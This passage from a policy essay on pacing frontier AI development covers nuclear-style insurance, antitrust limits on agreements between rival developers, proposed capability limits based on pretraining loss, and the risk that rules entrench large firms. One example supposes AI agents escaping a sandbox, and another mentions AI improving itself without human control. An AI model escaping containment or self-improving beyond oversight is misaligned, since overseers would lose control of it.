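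The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American nuclear operators' liability and required them to carry insurance. Since 1975, if an accident at any reactor costs more than its own policy covers, the owners of all American reactors have had to contribute, currently up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. However, the public bears any damage above the cap.

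None of the three state AI laws requires such insurance. Like liability, insurance could reduce extinction risk only indirectly, through precautions against smaller disasters.

### Agreements among rivals

AI developers could agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei's September essay called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said these would need government support because competition law makes some of this difficult, and he asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

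On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued the companies that provide them. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. The companies didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, although the staff said competition makes that hard.

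Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but an actual agreement would be legally risky. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that competitors can't defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

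There is good reason to be strict about agreements that competitors describe as protecting the public, because they may mainly protect the competitors from having to improve. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying cleaner cars by using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to avoid competing over it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

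Sharing information about a danger is much safer legally than agreeing on when to release a product. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a sandbox, Google can fix the same flaw and still compete just as hard. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Congress has supported such exchanges before, with a 2015 law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyberattacks.

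OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between sharing information and fixing a speed. Each developer would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own loss figures. He welcomed the idea but said that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which a developer could use to make its models much better at writing code while staying within the limit.

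Each developer would adopt these limits on its own, which may make them easier to defend in court than a joint decision. Published figures also help each company see whether its rivals are slowing down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models this makes restraint easier to sustain. Someone would still have to check the figures, which embedded evaluators could do.

### Which remedies change the race

The table compares who has to take part in each remedy.

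| Remedy | In other industries | In frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Every American airline and aircraft maker | Nobody, though OpenAI let METR in once |
| Incident reports | Airlines for accidents; pilots volunteer near misses | Frontier developers, for grave incidents, in California and soon New York |
| Outside inspection | All American nuclear operators | Volunteers; large developers under Illinois law from 2028 |
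| Monitoring after sale | Drug makers can't opt out of Sentinel | Only what each developer does itself |
| Recall | All carmakers | Developers selling in the EU |
| Liability | All firms, some with a cap | All developers, if victims can prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | All American reactor owners | Nobody |

Investigations, incident reports and monitoring mainly help firms learn what is dangerous. A developer that learns of a hazard may fix it, but it still earns more by being first. These remedies would have helped most at General Motors, where the engineers didn't recognize the hazard. They would help less at a company that knows the danger but fears its competitors more.

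Liability and risk-based insurance change what each firm gains from cutting corners. A speed limit is the strongest remedy, because a developer that obeys it knows its rivals must obey it too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that Congress require testing and audits, as well as "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Only the speed limits would directly slow the race between companies, though the testing rules would improve how each company behaves.

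Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws, as written, cover any developer with users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer in the world. They would be harder to enforce against a Chinese company that publishes open weights and has no American office. Agreements between governments are much less developed. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could stop an accident from turning into a crisis but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

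### When large firms turn rules against small ones

In 1980 a trade association was about to vote on whether its model electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. The makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Plastic can give off toxic fumes in a fire, so the steel companies had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to oppose the change. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from liability.

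Many people suspect the big AI developers of something similar. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal view, companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

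The objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $10 million. State lawmakers have responded by imposing the most expensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company could still train a dangerous model, however, and the threshold would have to change if that became common. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Publishing a safety plan is also cheaper for a newcomer than meeting a long list of technical requirements.

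If the largest developers owned Trout's mutual insurer, they could set a newcomer's premium high enough to keep it out of the market. To prevent this, a regulator would have to approve the premiums, or the law would have to guarantee newcomers the same terms for the same risk. Safety talks between developers raise a similar problem. Governments could reduce it by sending an official to the meetings, inviting smaller companies and publishing what the participants agree.

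A limit on capability also affects the leader differently from a rule that adds costs, because the leader reaches the limit first. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead when it reaches a common limit, and it has to wait four months until it can monitor its models well enough. A smaller rival below the limit can keep training, so the lead has shrunk to two months by the time the leader moves on. A company that wanted to protect its position would do better to ask for costly paperwork requirements than for such a limit.
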